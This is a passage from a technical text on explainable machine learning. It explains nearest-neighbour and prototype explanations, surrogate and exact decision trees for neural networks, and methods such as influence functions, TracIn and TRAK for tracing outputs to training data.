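Suppose the network has four layers and the program finds five neighbours at each. For a photo of a panda, 17 of the 20 neighbours might be pandas and 3 might be school buses. The program then checks how many inputs in a separate labelled set have at least three neighbours from outside their correct class. If 40 out of 100 do, the class "panda" scores 40 percent. The program scores every other class the same way and outputs the class with the highest score. That score is the photo's credibility. A second measure,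 confidence, is high when all the other classes have low scores.

An attacker might make tiny changes to the photo that cause the network to classify it as a school bus. The early layers may still place it among pandas while the later ones place it among buses. If ten neighbours are pandas and ten are buses, ten disagree with whichever class the program chooses. If only one of the 100 labelled inputs had at least ten disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 1 percent. The user can also see at which layer the neighbours changed.

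Papernot and McDaniel tested their program on distorted images and images from classes missing from the training data. For these images, credibility was below 10 percent, whereas an ordinary network's confidence was 20 to 50 percent. However, the program has to store and search the representations of every training case at every layer. A complete explanation also lists the neighbours from all the layers, so it can be very long.

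Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, use only one layer. They train a language model on a task as usual and store its internal representation of each training text, taken from just before the last layer. They then replace the last layer with one of three simple classifiers:

- k-nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the closest training texts.
- A decision tree, which takes a vote among the training texts in the leaf that the input reaches.
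- L-means, which groups the training texts into two or three clusters and gives the input the majority class of the cluster with the nearest centre.

They tested these on two tasks. In ToxiGen, the program has to decide whether a statement is toxic, based on 9,900 statements that people had rated. In e-SNLI, which contains about 569,000 pairs of sentences, it has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. These are the accuracies of three original networks, and the change in percentage points with each replacement:

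| Task and network | Original | Neighbours | Tree | L-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, BART | 80.85% | +0.74 | +0.32 | −0.96 |
| ToxiGen, DeBERTa | 82.77% | +0.96 | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen, Flan-T5 | 81.38% | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| e-SNLI, BART | 90.28% | +0.11 | −0.92 | −2.82 |
| e-SNLI, DeBERTa | 91.75% | −0.77 | +0.18 | −0.84 |
| e-SNLI, Flan-T5 | 90.85% | −0.62 | +0.01 | −0.12 |

Most of the changes in accuracy are small, but accuracy is a poor measure of how many toxic statements are caught on ToxiGen, where only about a quarter of the statements are toxic. The original DeBERTa network caught 74 percent of the toxic statements, compared with 68 percent with nearest neighbours and 62 percent with the tree. A moderator might consider that too large a loss to accept for an explanation.

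Su and colleagues also tried four larger language models, each with seven to eight billion parameters, without training them on the tasks. The simple classifiers did much better than the models' own answers. This comparison probably favours the classifiers, which could learn from labelled examples.

A wrapper box doesn't imitate the original network, and the two can give different outputs. The examples are therefore faithful only if the developer uses the wrapper box to classify inputs. If the original network still classifies the inputs, the examples are just model-based neighbours.

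The distance is also much harder to explain than TiMBL's. A reader could check the distance between two Dutch nouns using twelve named weights, but these networks represent a text as about a thousand unnamed numbers. The program can show that two statements are close, but not what they have in common. The tree's path is unreadable too, because it consists of tests on those numbers, so only the examples in the leaf help a reader.

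Showing fewer examples than the program used can also make its output look wrong. Suppose five neighbours vote and, from nearest to farthest, they are toxic, benign, benign, toxic and toxic. The output is "toxic", but two of the three nearest are benign. Su and colleagues suggest that showing the nearest examples whose majority matches the output may be more intuitive in such cases. However, the user would then not learn that most of the closest examples belonged to the other class. Showing the full vote count as well would avoid this.

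In all of these designs, the developer adds the neighbour search to a network that has already learned its representations. Ye, Leake and colleagues (2025), in *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor*, train both together. Each stored case has its own range B, and its vote depends on its weighted distance d from the input. If the range still has its starting value, the vote is:

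σ(4 − 8d/B), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

A case identical to the input has a vote of 0.98, one at half the range has 0.5, and one at the edge has 0.02. Training can change the ranges, the feature weights, the strength of each case's vote and the representations. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, this system got 68.8 percent right, compared with 68.9 percent for an ordinary network of similar design. On photos of house numbers, the figures were 86.7 and 87.5 percent. Both networks were small, and much more accurate ones exist, so it is not yet known whether the result holds for them.

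The cases this system shows can be convincing or puzzling. For the film review "I loved looking at this movie", the most active case was "I loved this film", with a vote of 0.47. The next, with 0.17, was a negative review with no obvious connection to the input. A faithful explanation includes both. For these larger data sets, the system compares each input with only a sample of the stored cases (500 in the best image results), so the examples a user sees depend partly on the sample.

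### Finding the examples that would change the decision

Someone who wants to challenge a decision may ask which training cases would have to be removed for the output to change. Su and colleagues look for such a set with a simple search. They rank the training cases of the output class by distance from the input and remove them in groups, nearest first, until the output changes. They then search the removed cases for a smaller set whose removal still changes the output.

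For example, suppose three neighbours vote and the nearest training statements are, in order, toxic, toxic, benign, toxic and benign. The output is "toxic" by two votes to one. If the program removes the first statement, the fourth gets a vote and the output stays the same. If it also removes the second, the votes are benign, toxic and benign, and the output changes to "benign", so the set has two members.

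Su and colleagues tested this search with DeBERTa's representations. They also tried two methods by Yang and colleagues, which work with a linear classifier and estimate the effect of removing cases.

| Method | ToxiGen: outputs changed | ToxiGen: median cases removed | e-SNLI: outputs changed | e-SNLI: median cases removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |
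| L-means | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |
| Decision tree | 12.0% | 24 | 3.2% | 89 |
| Yang, fast | 27.1% | 51 | 0.4% | 76,446.5 |
| Yang, slow | 26.5% | 33 | 0.1% | 2 |

The search always succeeds with nearest neighbours because it can draw on all the training cases, whereas with the tree it can remove only cases from a single leaf. Yang and colleagues designed their methods for two-class tasks, which may explain why the methods almost never worked on e-SNLI.

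The size of the sets matters as much as the success rate. A user would have to challenge 211 training statements to overturn a typical ToxiGen decision, which is hardly practical. Su and colleagues point out that a large set can also be a good sign, because it means the decision doesn't depend on a few doubtful cases.

Another limitation, which Su and colleagues acknowledge, is that their program doesn't retrain the network after removing a case, so the network's representations still reflect that case. If a company deleted the 211 statements and retrained everything, the distances would change, but the output might stay the same.

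### Prototype networks and "this looks like that"

Some networks compare the input with a small number of learned prototypes instead of all the training cases. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) describes a network that classifies a handwritten digit as a 3 because the digit is close to a prototypical 3. ProtoPNet (2019) does this with parts of images. According to the survey *xAI-CV* (2025), each ProtoPNet prototype comes from a patch of a training image. The network computes representations of the input image's regions, measures how similar each region is to each prototype, and combines the similarity scores into a score for each class. The user sees which part of the image matched which patch ("this looks like that").

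The similarity scores determine the output, but users usually see only the highest ones. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) shows why this can be insufficient, using an example with two kinds of penguin. Two prototypes represent emperor penguins and two represent royal penguins, and each adds ten times its score to its class's total. (This leaves out a fifth prototype, which occurs in both species.) In one image, the emperor prototypes score 8 and 3, and the royal prototypes score at most 2 each. The emperor class therefore gets 110 points and the royal class at most 40.

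If the user sees only the prototype with a score of 8, they know only that the others score no more than 8. The two royal prototypes could then contribute up to 160 points together, so the explanation doesn't rule out a royal penguin. If the explanation also includes the second prototype, no other score can be above 3. The royal penguin then gets at most 60 points, so the two prototypes shown are together a sufficient reason for the output.

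A more basic problem is that the network may not have matched what a person sees. *This looks like what?* (2025) notes that some matches don't look similar to people, because the network compares representations rather than pictures. Even when two patches look similar, the user can't tell whether the match depends on colour, shape or something else. The highlighted area can also be inaccurate. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) adds that networks such as ProtoPNet don't learn an image for each prototype, so no one can verify what a prototype stands for.

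*Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) describes a network whose inputs had three channels, each of which could contain a handwritten digit. The network classified one input as a 3 when the correct answer was 2. The best-matching prototype came from a training image with the digits 3, 0 and 3, but the network had mainly matched the blank areas to the right of the digits. The researchers could see this because the explanation marked the matching region. Without that marking, the training image might have misled a user into thinking that the network had confused two similar digits.

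Researchers can test what a match depends on by changing the input. If a bird's head still matches a prototype after its colour changes, the match didn't depend on the colour. *This looks like what?* recommends such tests over descriptions written by another AI model, which may sound right without being faithful to the network. Researchers often use less direct measures. *Engram Memory Network* (2026), for instance, chooses prototypes for each input and evaluates them with automatic measures of visual similarity, since tests with people were not feasible. Such measures can show that two images look alike, but not that the network matched them for that reason.

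### Neighbours in language models

Language models can also use stored examples directly. *A Rose by Any Other Name Would Smell as Sweet* (2025) describes a method that Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020. The program stores the model's internal representation of every context in the training text, together with the word that came next. To predict a word, it finds the nearest stored contexts and mixes their next words with the model's own prediction:

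P(word) = λ · P_neighbours(word) + (1 − λ) · P_model(word)

The neighbours contribute to the decision here, and λ sets how much. Suppose the neighbours give "by" a probability of 80 percent and "through" none, while the model alone gives "by" 20 percent and "through" 50 percent. If λ is 0.25, mixing gives "by" 35 percent and "through" 37.5 percent. The program outputs "through", although none of the neighbours continued with that word. A user therefore needs to see both parts of the calculation.

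*Prototype Language Models* (2026) divides the model's score for each possible next word into contributions from a few active prototypes and a remainder that no prototype accounts for. It then retrieves training contexts for each prototype. In one example, the contexts for a single prototype involved care and love, effort, and creativity. A reader could link such a broad group to many different words, so the size of a prototype's contribution is more informative than its theme.

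A simpler option is to put similar cases into the model's prompt. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) tests this with patients' medical notes. The researchers added five similar patients to each prompt, and the predictions did not improve. They also measured how well the five patients' outcomes alone predicted death. In a separate analysis, they estimated how closely the model's answer followed the number of deaths among the five, and how closely it followed its earlier answer from the note alone. This check is useful because a model can make little use of the examples in its prompt.

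With language models, different methods often pick out different training examples. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. The methods used the model's internal representations, a separate text-comparison model, shared words, or gradients, which are used to estimate the effect of training on an example. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately on how to rank the training texts. Agreement between different kinds was low and varied by task, but was similar across models.

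The choice of method affects which examples a user sees, as does the choice between gain ratio and information gain in TiMBL. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that a complete picture may require combining methods. For a single output, a developer should at least report which similarity measure produced the list.

### Access to the training data and privacy

All of these explanations require keeping the training data and showing parts of it to users. Dodge notes that this is easiest with tables of data and much harder with the huge text collections used to train models such as GPT-3. Like IGTree, a wrapper box with a decision tree needs the stored training examples only to explain its decisions.

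Even when the data are available, the developer may not be allowed to show them. Dodge gives the example of an explanation, from a car insurance study, that describes a previous customer called Claire. She was 38, had been driving for 18 years, drove 850 miles a month, made a quarter of her trips at night, and had an accident the following year. Changing her name might not protect her, because someone who knew her could recognise her from the other details. Dodge also asks whether someone whose package a robot failed to deliver should be able to see information about other people's deliveries.

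Leake replies that other kinds of explanation can also reveal confidential information, such as trade secrets, and that privacy in case-based explanation has received little research. One possible solution is to show artificial cases, but these have no real outcomes to support the decision. With a neighbour classifier, the explanation would also no longer be a complete trace, because the artificial cases didn't vote. A developer could instead show the real cases only to an auditor bound to secrecy, and give the user just the vote count and the distances.

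## Imitating a neural network with a tree

A neural network has no decision path to report, because it passes every input through the same layers. A developer can train a decision tree as a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network's outputs, and report the tree's path instead. That path shows the surrogate's steps, not the network's. A developer can also let a tree make some or all of the decision, or convert the network into a tree that computes exactly the same function.

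### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented TREPAN, a program that builds a surrogate tree using nothing but the network's outputs. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on all training cases and replace their correct classes with the network's outputs.
2. Pick the node where further tests could improve the imitation most. The program scores each node n by reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)), which is the share of inputs that reach the node times the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
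3. If fewer than 1,000 training cases reach the node, generate artificial inputs that pass all the tests on the path so far, and run the network on them.
4. Choose the test with the highest gain ratio, then try to extend it to an m-of-n test, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n conditions.
5. For each new branch, generate more inputs. Make the branch a leaf if it is at least 95 percent certain that 95 percent of the inputs there get the same class.
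6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no node needs another test or the tree has 15 tests.

In step 2, a node that 30 percent of inputs reach, with 80 percent agreement, scores 0.06. It takes priority over a node that 5 percent reach with 50 percent agreement, which scores 0.025.

An ordinary tree has very few training cases left for choosing tests near the bottom. The artificial inputs in step 3 solve this problem. But TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, so it can generate impossible combinations, and the tree may then include tests for inputs that never occur.

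Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets and compared it with C4.5 trees trained directly on the data:

| Data | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
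| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

The TREPAN trees were smaller and more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four datasets, though the difference in accuracy on the promoters data was not statistically significant. The tests in the TREPAN trees were longer, averaging 3.6 conditions on the protein data.

On the promoters, the tree disagreed with the network on one test case in seven. Because there are only two classes, exactly one of the two models was right each time they disagreed. The accuracy figures imply that only the network was right on almost 9 percent of the test cases and only the tree on almost 6 percent. When only the tree was right, a user would get a sensible path to the right answer as the explanation for the network's wrong answer.

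### What fidelity measures

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate g gives the same output as the model h that it imitates:

fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[g(x) = h(x)]

The sum runs over n test inputs, and 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they are not.

High agreement between a tree and a network is less impressive than it looks, because two accurate models agree on most cases anyway. On the votes data, the network was right on 92.2 percent of the test cases and C4.5 on 89.2 percent. With two classes, they must have agreed on at least 81.4 percent, even though C4.5 learned nothing from the network. That minimum is the baseline for judging TREPAN's 95.9 percent agreement with the network.

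Fidelity also counts only outputs, so a surrogate can score well with the wrong tests. Suppose a network decides on loans using three yes-or-no features: a steady job, savings, and freedom from other debts. It outputs "approve" if at least two of them are "yes", and it ignores whether the applicant owns a home. Of 100 applicants, 50 meet at least two conditions and 50 do not. Each condition alone matches the network's output for 80 applicants, but home ownership happens to match it for 95:

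| Network's output | Owns a home | Rents |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 48 | 2 |
| Reject | 3 | 47 |

A surrogate limited to one test on one feature would therefore test home ownership, with 95 percent fidelity. For 48 applicants, it would give the path "owns a home" and the same output as the network, "approve". But if any of them sold their home and nothing else changed, the network would still output "approve", so the path is unrelated to the network's computation even where the outputs agree.

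TREPAN's artificial inputs would help here. If it added 900 inputs with independently drawn values, home ownership would match the network's output on only about half of them, and each of the three real conditions would match on about three quarters. TREPAN would then start with one of the real conditions and could extend it to the exact rule, "at least two of three". Unrealistic combinations of values waste tests, but they also separate the features a network uses from features that are only correlated with those. A developer can check any surrogate similarly by changing the feature that the path tests and running the network again.

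*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement between the outputs of a surrogate and the original model external fidelity, and notes that it does not guarantee that the two decide in the same way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar gap for open language models that stand in for closed ones. Two models could make similar predictions or have similar internal mechanisms and still give different importance to the same parts of the input.

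Perfect agreement between the surrogate and the network would make the surrogate's sufficient reasons, but not its path, valid for the network. That agreement would have to hold for every possible input, which a finite test set can't establish. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that it is NP-hard even to decide whether one tree is equivalent to a given collection of trees.

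Average fidelity over all inputs is also the wrong number to report for a single decision. If a tenth of the inputs reach a leaf where the tree and the network agree only half the time, overall fidelity can still be 95 percent. *ReasonX* instead uses the fidelity at the leaf, the estimated probability that the original model gives the same output for inputs that end there. In the loan example, this is 94 percent for home owners and 96 percent for renters, so it would not reveal that the test is irrelevant.

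### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, also trained a tree with the help of a network, but used the tree in place of the network. They wrote that the tree mimics the network's function but "works in a completely different way". The tree's path therefore shows how the tree reached the decision the user receives, but doesn't show how the network would have reached it.

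In a soft decision tree, each test gives a probability for each branch. At node i, the probability of going right for an input x is:

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x · wᵢ + bᵢ))

Here σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharp the test is. The filter wᵢ has one weight for each input feature, so when the input is an image, the filter can be displayed as one too. Multiplying the branch probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its leaf. Each leaf holds a fixed set of class probabilities, and the program uses those of the most probable leaf.

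The tree learns all its filters together, from targets that combine the correct classes with the network's predicted probabilities. Frosst and Hinton added a penalty for nodes that send nearly all inputs the same way, because the training otherwise tended to get stuck. These are the accuracies they report, with trees of depth 8 for the first two tasks and 9 for the third:

| Task | Tree trained on data alone | Tree trained with network's help | Network |
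|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Outcome of Connect Four games | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Printed letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

They do not report fidelity, but the accuracies set limits on it. On the digits, the tree and the network must have agreed on between 96.0 and 97.6 percent of the images. On the letters, the two could have agreed on at most 85.1 percent, so this tree would have been a poor surrogate for the networks used in training it.

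One node in a smaller digit tree separates only 3s from 8s, and its filter responds to the two areas where extra strokes would close a 3 into an 8. Most filters are harder to interpret. A path of eight tests on 784-pixel images contains 6,272 weights, and the reader has to judge by eye what each filter detects.

Averaging over all the leaves made the trees slightly more accurate. Frosst and Hinton decided against it because an explanation would then have to include every filter in the tree, which for a depth of 8 means 255 instead of 8.

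### Neural-backed decision trees

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces only the last layer of an image classifier with a tree, and calls the result a neural-backed decision tree. The tree takes its tests from the network's own weights, unlike the trees that Su and colleagues fitted on a network's representations.

The network's last layer has a list of weights for each class. The program groups classes with similar weights, pair by pair, until they form a tree, and gives each inner node the average weights of the classes below it. The researchers then retrain the network, from scratch where possible, with an added objective that rewards correct decisions by the tree. For one network, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes, fell from 75.9 to 61.9 percent without this objective and rose to 77.1 percent with it.

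Averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the scores, so the tree needs only the class scores. Suppose these are 3.2 for cat, 2.8 for dog, 4.0 for ship and 1.8 for truck. The animal node gets 3.0 and the vehicle node 2.9, which convert to probabilities of 52 and 48 percent. Within each group, the scores give these results:

| Class | Probability within group | Path probability |
|---|---|---|
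| Cat | 60% | 31% |
| Dog | 40% | 21% |
| Ship | 90% | 43% |
| Truck | 10% | 5% |

A conventional tree would follow the likelier branch at each node and output "cat". Wan and colleagues usually choose the path with the highest probability, so their program outputs "ship". This is more accurate because it can recover from an uncertain early step, but the reported path then includes a less likely branch. The program also computed the probability of every other path before choosing this one, and a user needs those competing probabilities to understand the choice.

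The approach loses little accuracy. With a larger network, the tree reached 97.55 percent on ten classes of photos, compared with 97.62 for the network itself. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the tree reached 76.60 percent against the network's 77.23. But the path starts from scores that the network has already computed, so it can't show why the network gave the ship a 4.0.

The nodes also have no names. Wan and colleagues take labels such as "animal" from WordNet, a dictionary of concepts arranged by meaning, and treat them as hypotheses. They test a label by running photos from unfamiliar classes, such as elephants for "animal", through the node. At the node they took to separate animals from vehicles, 80 to 95 percent of such photos followed the expected branch. In another test, however, the tree grouped 88 percent of seashore photos with vehicles that appear on a blue background.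 A user therefore could not tell from the path "vehicle, ship" whether the network had detected a hull or just water.

### The exact tree inside a network

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, showed that a network can be rewritten as a tree without changing any output. The argument is easiest to follow for ReLU networks, a common type in which each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum or 0, whichever is larger. A unit is "on" if its sum is positive. For a given set of "on" units, everything the network computes is a single weighted sum of the original features.

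Take a network with two features, two hidden units and one score:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

score = 2h₁ − h₂

It outputs class 1 if the score is above 0, and class 0 otherwise. The equivalent tree tests whether each unit is on:

| x₁ − x₂ > 0 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 > 0 | Score at the leaf | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 | 1 if the score is above 0 |
| Yes | No | 2x₁ − 2x₂ | always 1 |
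| No | Yes | 1 − x₁ − x₂ | always 0 |
| No | No | 0 | always 0 |

For the input (0.8, 0.3), both units are on, the score is 0.8 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.9, and the class is 1. The network computes the same score as 2 × 0.5 − 0.1. With more layers, the tests for later units depend on which earlier units are on, just as later tests in a tree depend on the branch taken.

This path is faithful because each test corresponds to a unit in the network. Only the order of the tests within a layer is arbitrary, because the network computes all the units in a layer at once.

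*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves the result for networks of this type. It extends to other piecewise-linear units, whose output follows a straight line within each of several ranges. Aytekin states it for every kind of unit, but units with smooth curves would require a tree with infinitely many branches.

A tiny network's tree can help explain its behavior. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute y = x² for x between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree has 16 leaves, but only five remain after removing redundant tests (a number below −1.16 is always below 0.32, for example). For any x above 1, the network computes 3.47x − 2.83. That gives 4.11 for x = 2, close to the correct 4, but 14.52 for x = 5 instead of 25. A reader can see from the path why the network fails outside its training range.

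The tree can be too large for a user to read, and so can a single path. Aytekin notes that 64 units in the first layer are enough to produce at least 2⁶⁴ branches. A user needs only one path, but it has one test for each hidden unit, and each test can involve every feature. For images of 784 pixels and a network with 10,000 hidden units, the path would contain almost eight million weights.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, shrink the tree by building only the branches that the available data reach. They estimate that the tree for a network with 10,000 hidden units would still require 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, and most of the networks in their feature-importance experiments had only 12 hidden units. An unfamiliar input may need a branch that the program never built, and a developer then has to return to the original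 network. Monke and colleagues describe the resulting trees as "too complex to understand" and summarise them with scores for each feature.

### Recent surrogates and language models

Larger surrogates are still much easier to read than exact trees, but their decisions can differ substantially from the original network's. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a tree to imitate a neural network that chooses how to reconfigure a power grid. The tree has 100 leaves and paths of up to 18 tests. It picked the network's preferred action in 78.3 percent of the test situations. In the rest, its path led to a different action. A collection of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes matched the network's preferred action in only 63.3 percent.

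Language models can now write surrogates. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model wrote formulas to imitate 32 medical models that it could only query. For 28 of them, its formulas had a higher R² than a human analyst's, where R² is the share of the variation in a model's outputs that a formula reproduces. Its formulas were least faithful for neural networks, and the lowest R² for any model was 0.923, for a neural network, averaged over three runs. They were also harder to read, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 in the analyst's.

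A tree can also imitate a language model. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) describes a tree that learns from a language model's answers to status reports while the system is running. When the language model contradicts a rule in the tree, the program compares the features of the two reports in a fixed order and adds a test on the first one that differs. The tree uses a rule to answer only after the language model has confirmed that rule in more than one episode, and all other reports go to the language model.

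When the tree makes the decision, its path records how the decision was made. The path may still misrepresent why the language model gave its answers, because the first feature on which two reports differ may not be the one that changed the model's answer. A program could test this by changing only that feature and running the language model again.

Other researchers have language models write the tree without training cases. Knauer, Koddenbrock and colleagues (2024), in *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, found that such trees sometimes beat trees learned from data on small data sets. Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025), in *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, have the language model estimate the class probabilities used to choose each test. These trees don't imitate another classifier, so their paths are faithful and fidelity doesn't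 apply. But a user who doubts a leaf can't ask for the training cases behind it, because its probabilities are the language model's estimates, not counts of real cases.

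## Tracing an output to the training cases that influenced it

A training case can be very similar to an input and still have no effect on the class the classifier assigns to it. The influence of a training case is how much the output would change if a developer removed the case or gave it a different weight in training. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, a developer can measure this exactly by deleting the case and recounting the votes. For a neural network, the developer would have to retrain the network without the case, which usually takes too much computation to do for every case, so researchers estimate the result.

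### Deleting votes

The noun *faun* got *-tje* by 43 votes to 20, so no single noun had any influence on the class. To reverse the decision, someone would have to delete 24 of the 43, which leaves 19 votes against 20. Deleting 23 produces only a tie. (This assumes that the feature weights stay the same.)

Measuring the vote share instead of the class gives a different result. Deleting one noun with *-tje* lowers that suffix's share from 68.3 to 67.7 percent, while deleting one with *-etje* raises it to 69.4 percent. Each *-etje* noun therefore moves the share about twice as far as each *-tje* noun, even though all 63 nouns are probably at the same distance from *faun*.

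Even if an output came from a single training case, that case may have no influence on it, because removing the case might not change the output. TiMBL gave *tuin* the suffix *-tje* based on one neighbour. Without that noun in the training data, it would have used the next nearest ones, which might well take the same suffix.

### Influence functions

Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers inside its layers, to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how the loss on an input x would change if a training case z had slightly more weight in training. They used a formula from statistics:

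influence(z, x) = − ∇L(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training case, which lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. ∇L(x) is the same gradient for the input. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse makes the influence larger in directions where the other training cases constrain the parameters weakly.

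Removing one of n training cases lowers its weight by 1/n, so the predicted change in the loss is −influence/n. If this change is positive, the network would do worse on the input if trained without the case, so the case helped.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter, which it outputs for every input, and training sets it to the mean of three values, 1, 2 and 6, which is 3. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for the value 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing the 6 changes the parameter by −3/3 = −1, to 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5, a change of −1.5, so the predicted change is a third too small. With 1,000 values it would be only 0.1 percent too small.

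The formula assumes that the parameters minimise the training loss and that this loss is smooth and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Deep networks generally meet neither condition. Koh and Liang therefore replaced the loss near the trained parameters with a bowl-shaped approximation and tested the estimates by removing cases. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small neural network, the correlation was 0.86 across the 100 most influential images. But this network had only 2,616 parameters. Also, after removing an image, they continued training from the existing parameters, so the test doesn't show what a fresh training run would have produced.

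The formula shows two reasons why influence can differ from similarity. First, cases with a high loss have large gradients, so unusual or mislabelled cases can have a large influence. Second, the Hessian accounts for the effect the other cases would have if one were missing. In a task with handwritten 1s and 7s, Koh and Liang found training 7s that made the classifier less confident that a test image was a 7, because the model treated them as very different from it. In another task, a photo of a dog was among the training images that most helped a network to recognise a fish. A search for similar images of the same class would never return that photo, and few users would accept it as an explanation for "fish".

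Their hospital example shows how influence can trace a model's errors to particular training cases. The model predicted which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data contained 24 children, 3 of whom had returned. The researchers deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of its 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But for one misclassified child, the 4 children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

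### TracIn and representer points

Removing one case at a time gives misleading results when the training data contain near-copies, because removing one copy changes almost nothing even if the copies together determine the output. Similarly, no single noun determined the suffix of *faun*. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid this problem by estimating what each case contributed while the network was learning.

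In its idealized form, the TracIn method assumes a network that learns from one case at a time. If a training step on a photo of a cat lowers the loss on the input being explained from 0.90 to 0.85, the photo gets a credit of 0.05. If later steps on the same photo add credits of 0.02 and −0.01, its influence is 0.06. The credits of all training cases add up exactly to the total fall in the loss on that input.

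In practice, networks learn from batches of many cases, and there is no obvious way to divide a change in the loss among them. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the one-case assumption unrealistic. Developers would also have to know the input before training started. Pruthi and colleagues therefore use checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

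TracIn(z, x) = Σ ηₜ · ∇L(z) · ∇L(x)

The sum runs over the checkpoints t, ηₜ is the training step size at checkpoint t, and both gradients are computed there. A case scores high if steps that reduced its loss also reduced the loss on the input.

To test TracIn, the researchers gave 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 photos a wrong label, then ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 percent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. This is good evidence that TracIn helps with cleaning data, but weaker evidence that it helps explain a classifier's decisions, because the test did not measure the effect of one image on another.

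Representer points, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, introduced, divide a class score among the training cases:

score(x) = Σ αᵢ · (fᵢ · f)

Here f is the input's internal representation just before the last layer, fᵢ is that of training case i, and αᵢ is positive if the case is evidence for the class and negative if it is evidence against it. A less similar case can contribute more than a more similar one if its α is larger. For example, a case with a similarity of 4 and an α of 0.5 adds 2 points, while one with a similarity of 10 and an α of 0.1 adds 1.

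For the equation to be exact, the loss must include a penalty on large weights in the last layer, and training must continue until the gradient for that layer is zero. At that point, the penalty's gradient cancels the gradient from the training cases, so the weights are a weighted sum of the cases' representations.

Negative cases can help a developer find labels to fix. When a network labelled an antelope as a deer, the cases that counted most against "antelope" were photos that showed antelopes with another animal and were labelled as the other animal.

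For an existing network, Yeh and colleagues retrain the last layer to imitate the network's own outputs. In one test, the retrained and original outputs had a correlation of almost 1. Pruthi and colleagues object that the result is still a different model. A larger limitation is that the method takes the representations as given, so, like wrapper boxes, it leaves out any effect a training case had on the earlier layers.

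### Checking the estimates by retraining

A list of influential cases may look convincing without being right, so Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a test called the linear datamodeling score:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data.
2. Train the network on each subset and record its output for the input in question.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the cases in it. This is the predicted output.
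4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and the real outputs.

Suppose three cases A, B and C have scores of 3, 1 and −2. Adding the scores gives predictions of 4 for A and B, 1 for A and C, and −1 for B and C. If the retrained networks output 5.0, 2.5 and 2.8, the last two are in the wrong order and the rank correlation is 0.5. The correlation would be 1 if the order were right, even if the sizes were wrong. Because the test measures the effect of removing random groups, a good result also doesn't guarantee that the top five cases in a list are the right ones.

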